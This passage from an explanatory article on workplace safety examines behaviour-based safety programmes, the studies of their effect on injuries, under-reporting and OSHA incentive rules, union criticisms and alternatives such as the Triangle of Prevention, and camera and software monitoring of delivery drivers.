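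Aviation comes closest to the critics' picture, with nine of 30 reports citing individuals but no organization. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* cites an analysis of 27 major aviation accidents in which investigators deemed pilots or crew the main cause of 26. Holloway and Johnson found individual causes of any kind in only 70 to 73 per cent of their aviation reports, so the two analyses must differ considerably in which accidents they covered or how they coded them. AeroSafety World's *The Organizational Accident. Or Not* (2017) describes a shift in aviation over time from blaming pilot error to also identifying many earlier factors.

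The NTSB doesn't employ the drivers and pilots it investigates, and Holloway and Johnson left out its shorter reports, so their result is weak evidence of what happens when a company investigates itself. Supervisors and investigation teams wrote Manuele's 1,700 reports, which are closer to that case, but he doesn't say how many stopped at the worker. Using Holloway and Johnson's counting method on employers' own reports would be a better test of the critics' charge.

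### When the worker's action is worth changing

Heinrich was right that workers' unsafe acts often contribute to accidents, but wrong to treat them as the only cause. In the Pennsylvania figures that undermine his argument, unsafe acts contributed to 97 per cent of the deaths in the 1953 cases, a higher share than he claimed for accidents in general.

Engineering can't make conduct irrelevant either. Bayona and colleagues count a fall-arrest system as a direct control, but their definition only requires it to work despite mistakes unrelated to installing, using or checking it. Somebody still has to clip on the harness. A foreman who can't get the roof redesigned can make sure his crew clips on today, and it would be foolish to wait for the redesign.

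The NTSB investigated a coach that ran off a motorway near Victor, New York, in 2002. It found that the driver had fallen asleep because he had deliberately failed to rest while off duty. It also faulted a second driver who did nothing to stop him, and the companies that were supposed to oversee them both. A better-run company might have caught the problem, but the driver could also have prevented it by resting.

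The US Department of Energy has used a stricter rule, which Manuele quotes with approval. Under it, investigators should not hold a worker responsible for an unsafe act until they have shown that the hazard analysis, the supervision and the safety review of procedures were all adequate. They therefore have to examine the organization before they blame a worker. But the rule, applied literally, would have cleared the driver in the coach crash because his company's oversight was inadequate, which seems too generous to a man who chose not to sleep.

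## How do behaviour-based safety programmes work, and do they reduce injuries?

In behaviour-based safety programmes, observers watch people work and give them feedback. Companies that adopt these programmes usually record fewer injuries afterwards. But many studies of them have no comparison group, and recorded injuries can fall without anything getting safer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real. The evidence for guards, barriers and other engineering controls is stronger.

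### The model behind the programmes

The programmes apply behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that explains what people do by what happens around them rather than by their attitudes. *Implementation of Behavior-Based Safety in the Workplace* (2024), a review of about 230 papers, describes the underlying model. An antecedent, such as a warning sign or an instruction, prompts a behaviour. The behaviour must be an act that an observer can see. A consequence follows the behaviour and makes the person more or less likely to repeat it.

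Behaviour analysts call a consequence of a behaviour a reinforcer if it makes that behaviour more frequent. A reinforcer can be something pleasant, such as praise, or relief from something unpleasant, as when a foreman stops nagging a worker who has put on his goggles. If a foreman praises tidy work and the workshop gets no tidier, the praise was not a reinforcer. A punishment is a consequence that makes a behaviour less frequent.

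The model fits the Massachusetts laundry that relied on signs and training to keep hands out of jammed machines. The signs and training were antecedents, but the consequences favoured reaching in, because maintenance was slow and a worker who waited for it could miss the quota and lose the job. The 2024 review makes a similar point about training courses, which usually supply many antecedents and very few consequences, so people can learn a rule and still break it.

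### How a programme runs

A programme often begins with records of past injuries. In the US Federal Railroad Administration's version, which Ranney, Nelson and Coplen (2005) describe, the organizers read the records to find the behaviours and conditions that commonly lead to injuries at a particular site, then turn these into a checklist. "Wears eye protection at the grinder" is a usable item because two observers would probably mark it the same way, whereas "takes care" is not.

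The choice of checklist items limits what the programme can achieve. If the organizers start from the most common injuries, the checklist will cover the causes of cuts and sprains, but deaths tend to come from other hazards. The organizers may also repeat mistakes in the injury reports. If a supervisor blamed an injury on "carelessness" when the press had no guard, the checklist may include keeping hands clear but not fitting a guard.

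Observers first watch without commenting, to establish a baseline. If this period is too short, workers may change their behaviour because they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In early programmes the observers were supervisors. During the 1980s many companies handed the job to employees, and in the 1990s some tried a partnership between employees and top management.

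Cooper's *Behavioral Safety Interventions* describes a typical observation between colleagues, in which the observer asks permission, watches the person work and gives feedback on the spot. In other programmes, observers watch a whole workgroup instead of one person. In the railway programme, observers also learn to give feedback in a positive way and to ask what gets in the way of working safely. A steering committee then looks for patterns in the answers.

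The organizers add up the marks to get a percent-safe score:

percent safe = safe marks ÷ (safe marks + at-risk marks) × 100

A crew with 160 safe marks and 40 at-risk marks scores 80 per cent. Managers may post the score on a graph and agree a goal with the crew, such as 90 per cent by the end of the quarter.

Rewards vary more than any other part of the method. In *Moving to the 2nd Generation in Behavior-Based Safety* (2001), the psychologist Thomas Krause, whose consulting firm sold such programmes, argues that feedback works better than prizes. He thinks someone who improves because of feedback cares about doing the job well, while someone who improves for a raffle ticket wants the ticket. Other behaviour analysts have used prizes. In *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance*, Fox, Hopkins and Anger studied two open-pit mines that gave workers trading stamps for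 avoiding injuries that made them miss work, and more stamps if nobody else in their group had such an injury. Workers also earned stamps for safety suggestions that the mine adopted. They lost stamps if they or a colleague got hurt, damaged equipment or failed to report an accident.

Some researchers end the study by withdrawing the programme. If the score then drops back, the feedback probably caused the rise, but the workers haven't kept the habit. If the score stays up, either the habit has lasted or something else caused the rise.

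### A better score with the same hazard

Suppose the laundry starts such a programme. Its checklist covers gloves, lifting, tidy aisles and what workers do when a machine jams. Each month observers make 200 marks, ten of which concern jams.

| | Safe marks, month 1 | Safe marks, month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed machines | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Everything else | 156 of 190 | 186 of 190 |
| Total | 160 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
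| Percent safe | 80% | 95% |

The score has risen by 15 points, but workers still reach into the machine in six out of ten jams. They wear their gloves and keep the aisles clear, which may well prevent a few sprains and cuts, but the danger of losing an arm hasn't changed.

Suppose the laundry had ignored the gloves and aisles and instead fitted guards that cut the power when someone opens them. Reaching in would no longer have been dangerous, so all ten marks for jams would have been safe, but the score would have risen only from 80 to 83. A manager who judged the programme by its score would prefer the gloves, because the score counts every mark equally and only a few marks are for the most dangerous behaviour in the building.

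A well-run programme could avoid this. If the observers asked why people reach into the machines, they would hear about the slow repairs and the quota. A steering committee with some money could then buy the guards. Much depends on whether the answers reach someone who can act on them or managers see only the 95 per cent figure.

The score can also mislead in simpler ways. Workers may work safely only while someone is watching, or observers may become lenient, particularly if they work alongside the people they score.

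### What the studies found

The most impressive figures come from a 1999 study by Krause and colleagues, which followed 73 programmes for up to five years. According to Krause's summary, injury rates averaged 26 per cent below the starting level in the first year and 69 per cent below it by the fifth. He says the improvement was similar at union and non-union sites, and at sites with high and low injury rates.

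The researchers compared repeated measurements from each site before and after the programme began there. Krause also used a multiple baseline design, in which sites start at different times. If injuries fall at each site soon after its own starting date, an industry-wide trend is a poor explanation.

This is better than a single before-and-after comparison, but it can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes a company made that year. A firm that pays consultants to improve safety probably repairs some equipment too. Firms may also call in consultants after an unusually bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway, but sites with low injury rates also improved, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The 69 per cent figure calls for particular caution because "up to five years" suggests that fewer sites contributed to the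 last figure than to the first. If sites that gave up dropped out of the average, the figure describes only the programmes that lasted.

Tuncel and colleagues pooled 13 studies in a 2006 meta-analysis, which the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination in York assessed for DARE, a database of appraised systematic reviews. Every study recorded fewer accidents or injuries after the programme, with falls ranging from 2 to 87 per cent. The combined count was 39 per cent lower than expected from earlier rates, a ratio of 0.61. However, the margin of error printed in the assessment doesn't include 0.61, so one of the figures must be wrong.

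Twelve of the 13 studies had no control group, and Tuncel and colleagues used only the treated group from the other one. They rated the quality of the studies as poor to marginal and advised caution. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination added that the results varied so much that combining them may have been a mistake, and that the reviewers had not tried to minimize publication bias, which arises when companies and journals publish successes but not failures. All 13 studies reported success, which could be due to publication bias or to the method working.

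*Effective Components of Behavioural Interventions Aiming to Reduce Injury within the Workplace* (Bowdler and colleagues, 2023) covers 19 reviews. Eleven reported some evidence of fewer injuries or accidents. Seven found changes only in outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or behaviour, and one, on construction workers, found no effect. Ten of the 19 described their own evidence as weak.

The count of 11 out of 19 reviews is weaker evidence about behaviour-based safety than it seems, because the reviews also covered needle-stick injury prevention, drug-free workplace schemes and education for farmers. One of the 11 was the meta-analysis by Tuncel and colleagues, so it doesn't count as separate support. The finding that ten reviews credited interventions that worked on several aspects of a problem at once is more useful.

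Comparing different kinds of safety measure bears more directly on the dispute, because a company with a limited budget has to choose between them. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions, found in searches up to July 2015. Sixteen of the studies were randomized trials, 30 compared treated and untreated groups before and after the intervention, and 54 used repeated measurements over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality.

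Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that measures aimed at groups or organizations are more effective than measures aimed at individual behaviour. Engineering controls reduced injuries most, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Combinations of measures were also effective, particularly if they included engineering controls. General coaching, feedback and safety training were less effective, and the researchers think that training does not work on its own. They suggest that behavioural programmes are less effective partly because they often use the same approach to prevent every kind of injury, without dealing with specific hazards.

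This supports the hierarchy of controls, but it doesn't show that behaviour-based safety fails. Dyreborg and colleagues class the evidence as "insufficient or limited" both for behaviour-based safety and for administrative controls, which would include the limits on working hours that Brent Churchill's union won after his death. Anyone who cites the review against peer observation should admit that it offers little support for rest rules either.

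More recent work has filled few of these gaps. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 666 results from 157 studies of safety training. Training improved learning by 1.18 standard deviations but indicators of safety by only 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained worker would know more than about 88 per cent of untrained workers but would do better on safety than only about 60 per cent. A company that judges a course by testing its staff afterwards will therefore overestimate how much safer they are.

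Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), researched by RAND Europe, covers 53 reviews published since 2015. Most of the reviews that assessed study quality rated it poor or moderate at best, and several warned that small samples or weak designs had probably inflated the results. RAND Europe also found that evaluations rarely used objective measures of safety, and added that researchers may be unable to assess an intervention at all if nobody has recorded injuries properly.

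### Injuries that nobody reports

A company knows about an injury only if somebody reports it, so the number it records depends on both how many injuries happen and what share of them people report. Suppose 20 people get hurt every year at a plant where workers report 90 per cent of injuries. If managers then offer a bonus for low injury figures and reporting drops to 60 per cent, recorded injuries fall from 18 to 12 a year, although 20 people still get hurt.

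| | Injuries that happened | Share reported | Injuries recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| With the bonus | 20 | 60% | 12 |

Recorded injuries have fallen by a third, but just as many people have been hurt. The company may also have become more dangerous, because it now learns about fewer of the hazards causing the injuries.

A change in reporting can also hide a real fall in injuries. If a programme persuades people to speak up, and the share of injuries reported rises from 60 to 80 per cent while actual injuries fall from 20 to 15 a year, the company records 12 injuries in both years even though injuries have fallen by a quarter. Peer observation might well increase reporting in this way, because it gets people talking about hazards.

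The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the published results. If injuries had not fallen at all, reporting would have had to drop from 90 per cent to about 55 per cent to produce the average fall of 39 per cent in the Tuncel meta-analysis, and to about 28 per cent to produce Krause's 69 per cent. Under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain the larger figure, but it could account for part of it, alongside the repairs and the sites that may have dropped out.

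Official records are little help in checking how many injuries workers leave unreported, because employers fail to report too. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) relays an audit finding that, on average, 59 per cent of American workplaces did not send OSHA their required yearly injury reports between 2016 and 2020. This figure doesn't measure how many workers kept quiet about injuries.

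### Bonuses and the law

Bonuses are the most likely reason for workers not to report injuries. A worker who reports a cut hand may lose a prize, and if the prize is for the whole crew, his colleagues may lose it too. The stamp scheme in the mines included group prizes, and its penalty for failing to report accidents looks like an attempt to counteract this incentive.

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, identified only six studies of safety incentives. Two of them had looked at whether incentives affected injury reporting, and both concluded that they did not. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told GAO that bonuses tied to injury rates might discourage workers from reporting injuries, as might drug tests after accidents. Their worry makes sense, but two studies are too few to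 confirm or dismiss it.

GAO also surveyed American manufacturers in 2010. It estimated that 22 per cent rewarded workers for low injury rates and 14 per cent rewarded particular behaviours, such as suggesting safety improvements. Far more, almost 70 per cent, had demerit systems that disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour.

OSHA has long preferred rewards for taking part in safety work. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some of the agency's suggestions, including T-shirts for safety committee members and a party when the whole company completes its training. These rewards are cheap, and workers don't lose them by getting hurt. The trade magazine ISHN reports that the agency also warned in 2012 that an employer would breach its duty to record injuries if it offered a bonus large enough to stop reasonable workers reporting them.

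In 2016 OSHA added a ban on retaliation to its record-keeping rule, and the ban is still in force. According to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, employers may not sack or otherwise penalise workers for reporting a work-related injury or illness. Their reporting procedures must not deter a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. The rule doesn't mention bonuses, so their legality depends on how OSHA interprets it.

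OSHA's *Interpretation of 1904.35(b)(1)(i) and (iv)* (2016) took a strict view of rewards for avoiding injuries. For example, if an employer raffles a $500 gift card every month in which no injury causes someone to miss work, cancelling the raffle simply because somebody reported such an injury would probably break the rule. The employer could instead hold the raffle in months when everybody followed legitimate safety rules.

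Two years later, OSHA (2018) replaced this guidance with a more permissive memo. Employers may now withhold a prize because of a reported injury if they take adequate precautions to make sure employees feel free to report. A statement promising no retaliation may not be enough, particularly if the prize is large. OSHA suggests rewarding workers who identify unsafe conditions, training everyone in their right to report, and accurately assessing how willing workers are to report. Deborah Berkowitz, a former OSHA policy director, told ISHN that the government was allowing industry "to further hide injuries and illnesses". The 2018 memo is the only letter of interpretation OSHA lists for this part of the rule.

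The memo describes these precautions as steps towards a workplace culture "that emphasizes safety, not just rates". So an employer can keep a bonus that gives workers a reason to hide injuries, and offset it with a course telling them not to. Behaviour analysts' own model predicts that the bonus will usually influence workers more than the course, because the bonus is a consequence and the course is an antecedent.

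Tying the bonus to the percent-safe score would remove the reason to hide injuries but would give observers a reason to mark their colleagues as safe.

### The behaviour analysts' reply

Behaviour analysts have a good answer to the charge that they blame workers. They look for the causes of behaviour in its antecedents and consequences, most of which managers control. By their theory, an investigator asking why a laundry worker reached into a machine should consider the quota before the worker's character. Explanations based on safety culture often start by saying that workers have a poor attitude to safety, which is more likely to end in blame.

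Krause calls a behaviour "enabled" if the worker can easily choose the safe option, such as holding a handrail on the stairs. If the stairs have no handrail, the behaviour is "non-enabled", and feedback will not help. A behaviour is "difficult" if the safe option takes extra effort, such as going to find a ladder. He reports that at many sites non-enabled and difficult behaviours are more common than enabled ones.

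Krause's firm also analysed 13,264 at-risk behaviours from several sites, using the reasons workers gave to observers. Most of the barriers to safe work concerned either facilities and equipment or the recognition of hazards. Krause concludes that the barriers lie mainly in equipment and management systems rather than in personal choice, and that observation therefore leads companies to repair things. The barriers in facilities and equipment support him, but those in hazard recognition are more doubtful evidence, because a manager who reads that workers fail to recognize hazards may well send them on another course. He also does not say how many of the barriers the companies removed.

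Krause also complains that some companies use the name "behaviour-based safety" for old-fashioned audits in which supervisors look for people to discipline, while others use it for prizes that depend on having no accidents. GAO's figures on demerit systems show how common discipline was, but not how many employers called it behaviour-based.

Defenders of the method can reasonably ask critics to judge it by its better examples, but if they say that any programme that fails was never a true one, no result can count against the method. Krause comes close to this when he says that poorly resourced programmes lead companies to conclude, wrongly, that they have tried the method and it didn't work. Confusion over names may also have weakened his case, since a review that groups careful programmes with careless ones could understate what the careful ones achieve. A fairer test would compare sites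 that fix the barriers their observers report with sites that only give feedback. It would also count injuries that workers can hardly conceal, such as those that put someone in hospital.

Krause later moved closer to the critics. In Safety+Health's *Consultant changes tune on behavior-based safety*, he said he would rather not use the term "behaviour-based safety" any more, and that organizations which treat safety as a matter of behaviour fail to fix their systems. He described a company where 20 per cent of workers at height don't attach their safety lines. Managers tolerate this until somebody falls, and then start disciplining people. An observer with a checklist would have recorded the unattached lines long before the fall, but the managers already knew about them.

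## What do trade unions object to in behaviour-based safety?

Trade unions object mainly that behaviour-based safety teaches people to work carefully around dangers their employer could have removed. They also say it makes workers watch one another, weakens union safety committees and makes it easier to discipline workers. North American unions developed most of this case between 1998 and 2011. Lessin thinks the programmes spread when they did because employers were cutting staff and lengthening shifts, and wanted another explanation for the injuries that followed.

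### Hazards before conduct

Lessin argued in 2002 that every injury requires a hazard. Nobody can behave riskily around a machine that can't hurt anyone, so employers should find and remove hazards before they turn to workers' behaviour. The United Steelworkers, a North American industrial union, makes the same argument in its training manual for members, *Behavior-Based Safety/'Blame-the-Worker' Safety Programs* (2010).

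Taken literally, this argument proves little, because every injury also requires a person to be there. It is stronger as a practical argument, because an employer can redesign a valve once but can't keep a thousand people attentive all day. The Steelworkers quote Al Chapanis, a human factors specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who said that everyone is sometimes careless, bored or tired, and that designers should build equipment to suit people as they are.

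In one of the manual's examples, workers at a chemical plant sampled sulphuric acid by holding an open cup under a valve on a pressurized line. When acid splashed one of them, managers blamed him for not wearing a face shield and acid suit, and threatened to discipline anyone else who went without. The union asked the joint safety committee of workers and managers to review the accident. The committee recommended putting the cup in a closed box with a glass door and the valve controls outside. It then found dozens of other sampling points with unsafe designs and started a programme to rebuild them.

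### Effort at the wrong end of the hierarchy

In 1998 James Howe, then at the United Auto Workers, wrote that behaviour-based safety "turns the hierarchy of controls upside down". Most items on a typical checklist belong at the bottom of the hierarchy. Other unions took up the phrase, including the Teamsters, a transport union, in an undated fact sheet, *Hazards of Behavior-Based Safety*, and UE, an electrical workers' union, in *Blame the Worker or Fix the Safety Hazard?*, apparently from 2022. The Steelworkers joke that "Identification, Evaluation, Duck!" replaces the usual sequence of identifying, evaluating and controlling a hazard.

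Frederick and Lessin (2000), in *Blame the Worker*, describe a worker who slipped on ice in the car park of a Midwest tyre factory with a behaviour-based programme. The official report gave the cause as "Worker's eyes not on path". It didn't mention that the car park needed clearing, or that nobody had cleared the pavement for several weeks.

The best evidence for this argument comes from another plant, which the Steelworkers don't name. Its programme began in 1995, aimed for more than 300 observations a week and took up over 7,500 hours a year. Between 1997 and 1999, OSHA cited the plant for violations that included 22 serious and two wilful ones, and proposed more than $240,000 in penalties. When the local union went through the observation records, only a handful mentioned the hazards the inspectors had found.

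The observers had apparently walked past the same hazards thousands of times. But the union chose the example, and one plant can't show that observers at other plants do the same. OSHA inspected the plant partly because of its high injury rate, so it may have been unusually dangerous before the programme started. Defenders of behaviour-based safety would say the programme was badly run. The Steelworkers themselves quote a 1999 book, edited by Thomas Krause, which says that behaviour-based safety cannot replace the hierarchy of controls.

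In November 2011 Workers Uniting, an alliance of the Steelworkers and the British and Irish union Unite, added the legal argument that many "pure" behavioural programmes don't conform to UK or European law, because employers must consider eliminating or engineering out a hazard before they rely on training and protective equipment (quoted in ISHN, *Global union rejects "behavioral safety"*, 2011). This is a good argument against an employer who only observes workers, but it doesn't apply to one who fits a machine guard first and then observes workers as well.

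### Workers as monitors

UE asks its members to imagine a company that offers a weekly prize of $1,000 to get people to wear ear protectors. Each time the company catches someone without them, it cuts the prize by $100 and posts the person's name. Workers then get angry with one another instead of asking why the machines are so noisy.

Lessin makes a similar complaint about programmes without prizes. Observers get special status and time away from their usual jobs, while the people they observe feel scrutinized. Full-time coordinators may get an office, access to senior managers and trips to conferences, which gives them a stake in the programme. The Teamsters say that this kind of monitoring causes fear and conflict among members.

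A company can reduce some of these problems by dropping the prizes, as Krause recommends, and keeping names off the observation forms. The awkwardness of correcting a colleague, which Brent Churchill had noticed when his company expected linemen to do it, is harder to remove. Lessin is also open about the union's own interest, saying that solidarity is a main source of union power. A programme could damage that solidarity and still prevent injuries, so harm to the union doesn't by itself show harm to safety.

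### Committees and bargaining

American labour law makes health and safety a mandatory subject of bargaining, so an employer with a union can't introduce a behaviour-based safety programme without offering to negotiate. The Steelworkers describe a company that tried to introduce STOP, an observation programme sold by the chemical firm DuPont, without making that offer. The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the board sided with the union, and the company abandoned the programme for its employees.

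The Steelworkers also say that many plants have abolished their joint safety committees or reduced their role after adopting behavioural safety. At the plant with 300 observations a week, the local union refused to accept a full-time behavioural safety facilitator unless the company also made the chair of the union's safety committee full-time. The company wouldn't agree.

Lessin adds that managers sometimes fix a problem through the behavioural programme after ignoring the union's requests to fix it. She objects because this makes the union look useless. Workers near the hazard still benefit from the fix, so this complaint is more about power than safety.

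Union power may affect safety in the longer run, though. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, promoted behavioural methods in a report. Rory O'Neill, editor of Hazards, a British magazine sympathetic to unions, replied that union organization greatly reduces accident rates and that these schemes might weaken the effect (Hazards, 2002). If he is right, a programme could prevent some injuries directly but allow others by reducing the influence of the people who press for repairs. Nobody seems to have measured the two effects together.

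### Discipline

Many programmes promise not to punish anyone for what observers see. Lessin replies that people who report an injury may still face an "inquisition" into what they did wrong, and that some employers run separate schemes for punishing injured workers. In one such scheme, the "Accident Repeaters Program", a worker with one or two injuries within a year or two goes on a list. The next reported injury leads to counselling, and further ones lead to a written warning, then suspension, then dismissal.

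Frederick and Lessin relay some evidence from the UAW that workers are afraid to report injuries. At a factory with a behavioural programme, a union representative asked 150 workers at shift meetings to raise their hands if they feared reporting an injury, and about half did. Suspecting that some were afraid even to raise a hand, the representative asked a later group to answer on paper, and 70 per cent said yes. The evidence is limited because a union official asked a leading question and the UAW reported no comparison with a factory that had no programme. Still, it would be a mistake to ignore a workforce in which most people say they are afraid to report an injury.

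It is less clear whether behaviour-based safety causes the discipline. Krause and other behaviour analysts reject punishment, but Frederick and Lessin found that the training materials of a DuPont-based programme at a New England defence manufacturer told managers to discipline infractions and "Not Wait for Injury". Observation at least gives employers who want to punish workers a list of behaviours to punish.

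### The Steelworkers' own investigations of deaths

The Steelworkers said that a member died at work every ten days, and that they had tracked their investigations of deaths for 20 years. In a paper that appears in the 2010 manual but has no figures later than 1999, they reported that unsafe acts were not "a prevalent root cause". They almost always found several root causes, which involved hazards and unsafe conditions. Examples included known hazards that nobody had corrected, missing safety devices, poor maintenance and higher production quotas.

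One death every ten days would come to about 730 over 20 years, so the union probably has a great deal of experience. But it does not say how many deaths it investigated or how often each cause appeared. Its list of causes is also confused. It includes falls and electrocution, which describe how someone died rather than why, and "human factors", which might cover the acts that the union says are uncommon.

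The Steelworkers' method is open to the opposite bias from Heinrich's, because it relies on local union advocates, who have reasons to blame managers. Their union also teaches that all injuries come from hazards, and someone who believes that will find a hazard behind every death and probably call it the root cause. DuPont, which sells an observation programme, reported from its own ten-year study that unsafe acts caused 96 per cent of injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays.

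The Steelworkers' record suggests that employers could usually have changed something that would have made the death less likely. It can't show how often the worker could have done so too. If union and company investigators classified the same deaths without seeing each other's answers, comparing the results would show how much the classification depends on who does it.

The union may also be right about deaths even if behavioural programmes prevent smaller injuries. The Workers Health and Safety Centre's *Behaviour-Based Safety*, an undated leaflet from a training body in Ontario, says the programmes may have had some success with minor injuries but do nothing about critical ones. The Steelworkers use the example of a Phillips chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, where an explosion killed 23 people in 1989, just after the plant had completed five million hours without an injury that caused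 anyone to miss work.

### The Morgantown post office

*Unions & behavior-based safety* (Winn, Frederick and Church, 1999) describes a small trial of the method, run with a union's agreement, at a post office in Morgantown, West Virginia, where mail carriers were having too many traffic accidents. Church, a manager there, drafted a plan for observation and feedback. All 61 members of the letter carriers' union took part from December 1997, while the branch's two other unions waited to see what happened.

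The union and local managers developed the training together, and the union designed the feedback cards. Carriers watched one another for safe reversing, seat belt use, lifting technique and similar habits, and either spoke to the colleague or filled in a card. The programme offered no prizes. Supervisors withdrew after three months and left the carriers to run it. A few months in, the carriers also began to observe managers, including whether they enforced safety rules even at the expense of production.

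Discipline was the main obstacle. The union steward said that it alone "might have killed the study before it even started". Both sides agreed that unsafe acts seen by a colleague would lead only to feedback, unless the police issued a traffic citation. The steward also said that discipline is sometimes the only way to get the correct behaviour, a concession missing from most union literature.

| | Same period in 1997 | During the programme |
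|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 24 | 20 |
| Vehicle crashes | 5 | 2 |

Numbers this small can easily change this much by chance, and the study had no comparison branch. Winn and colleagues also report that accidents fell by 79 per cent, from 24 to five, once they excluded trivial incidents. But 24 is the total for the earlier period before any exclusions, so they seem to have removed trivial incidents only from the later period. The 79 per cent figure is therefore too unreliable to use.

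The study is more useful as evidence about trust. Carriers and managers at Morgantown already got on well over safety, and carriers could stop delivering to a house with dangerous steps or a loose dog. An earlier observation programme there had failed, partly because only union workers were observed. The later programme shows that a union can accept the method when the union controls the details and managers are observed too. Winn and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their results answer Howe's criticisms. Howe's main point was that redesigning products and processes would achieve more, and nothing on the carriers' checklist could lead to a better van or a shorter route.

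### Where unions also try to change behaviour

Some unions have cooperated with these programmes, which consultants often describe as "worker-driven". The Steelworkers answer that when a company hires a consultant before inviting workers in, it has already made the main decision and leaves workers only minor ones. The Morgantown carriers had more say than that, although the original plan came from a manager.

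Unions also train their members in how to behave, and their disagreement with behaviour-based safety is largely about which behaviour to encourage, and in whom. The Steelworkers' manual lists "critical worker behaviors", such as reporting symptoms, refusing unsafe work and identifying managers who ignore problems, and includes a form for observing bosses. UE accepts rewards for workers who point out unsafe conditions, which is reinforcement in the sense behaviour analysts use.

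The manual admits that behavioural programmes address "some fraction" of the causes of injury and can bring a new commitment to safety from management. It also says that many workers believe injuries are their own fault. In a survey commissioned by the Workers Health and Safety Centre, 36 per cent of workers in Ontario attributed injuries and illnesses to their colleagues' unsafe actions. The centre calls this an outdated myth, but these workers see the work every day, and some may be describing what they have seen.

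### The Triangle of Prevention

The best-known union alternative is the Triangle of Prevention. The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, a union that later became part of the Steelworkers (USW), created it in the mid-1990s after a series of disasters in the petrochemical industry. USW's *Worker-Driven Triangle of Prevention Program Helps Improve Workplace Health and Safety* explains how it works:

1. A worker reports an accident or a near miss. Companies that join agree not to discipline anyone for reporting a near miss or being involved in one.
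2. Union members and managers investigate together, using a "logic tree", a diagram that traces the event back to its causes.
3. They link each root cause to a failure in one of seven systems: design and engineering, mitigation devices, maintenance and inspection, warning devices, training, procedures, or protective equipment.
4. They recommend a remedy as near to design and engineering as possible, and track it until someone has carried it out.
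5. They share what they learned with the rest of the site, the company and the industry.

Companies and outside grants fund the programme, and the union runs it. Everyone at the site, including managers, gets eight hours of training at the start and four more each year. The union says this helps to establish "a health and safety culture", so it is willing to talk about culture when it helps decide what that culture involves.

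None of the seven systems covers a person's conduct. USW's *Health, Safety and Environment Advocacy* describes the principle as "what failed, not who failed". This protects workers from unfair blame, but an investigator who followed it strictly would have nowhere to record that a driver chose not to sleep before his shift. Staffing and working hours aren't on the list either, although the union treats both as hazards elsewhere. John Scardella, who administers the programme, says the logic tree "can't be manipulated", but someone still has to decide which branches to draw and where to stop.

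Evidence that the Triangle of Prevention reduces injuries is weak. McQuiston, Cable and colleagues (2012) say in *Triangle of prevention* that the programme successfully involves unions and managers in investigations and has transformed workplaces. But the 11 authors include Scardella, Lessin and Glenn Erwin, who helped to create the programme. USW's *Two Unique Triangle of Prevention Sites, Two Different Awards* praises an investigation at a 3M factory in Guin, Alabama, which the company had almost closed years earlier because of its poor safety record. That is encouraging, but the union was giving the award to its own members. The programme is also fairly small, since 16 union locals sent people to its 2017 conference, according to USW's *Labor management strengthen worker driven triangle of prevention program*.

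Most studies of behavioural programmes are poor, but there are many more of them. The review by Dyreborg and colleagues gives good support to the Triangle's preference for engineering. Whether a union-run programme gets more engineering done is a separate question, and comparing completed repairs at similar refineries with and without the Triangle would help to answer it.

### Cameras and software

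Employers can now watch workers without asking a colleague to do it. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, writes that drivers delivering for Amazon in the United States work under continual surveillance from a Netradyne windscreen camera. An app gives each driver the day's route and delivery order. Rosenblum sees the whole system as a way to keep people working extremely fast.

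His article is an opinion piece, but the arrangement he describes could reproduce the problem at the Massachusetts laundry, where a quota made it hard for workers to follow a safety rule. If the camera marks a driver down for speeding and the route is too long to finish at a legal speed, the driver is at fault either for speeding or for not finishing. Amazon has the data to check whether this happens, by comparing the camera's alerts with the length of the routes.

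Cameras remove one of the older objections, that workers have to monitor one another, but strengthen the objection about discipline. A colleague's checklist covers a few minutes and can leave out names, while a camera in a van can cover a whole shift, and the employer knows who was driving.

In October 2026 the British Communication Workers Union (CWU) responded to a government consultation on workplace monitoring. Its response, summarized in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), draws on examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial work. The union says monitoring undermines trust, increases stress and sickness absence, and makes people more likely to leave, all of which costs employers money. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, also responded, in *Make Work Pay*.

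Unions also have new reason to suspect that employers use monitoring against them. Novara Media's *Amazon 'Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions'* (2026) describes what appears to be a training manual for a tool called Atlas, released in a court case between Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor. The British union GMB has accused Amazon of using "Orwellian" software to spy on workers. Atlas isn't a safety system, but a union that believes an employer ranks workers by how likely they are to organize will have little reason to trust that employer's safety cameras.

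The software is also starting to act on what the cameras record. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response to In-Cab Camera Data* that Netradyne has introduced AI agents for this, which the company describes as a shift from reporting what happened to driving "what should happen next". Automation could give supervisors more time to ask drivers why they braked hard or missed a sign, or it could mean that nobody asks them.

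A new study may improve the evidence on whether driver-facing cameras prevent crashes. The American Transportation Research Institute began the study in June 2026 and will collect safety figures from before and after trucking companies installed the cameras, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI launches study to assess safety benefits of driver-facing cameras* (2026). Unless the study also follows similar companies without cameras, it will have the same weakness as most studies of behaviour-based safety.

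## What changed between the two official accounts of Chernobyl?

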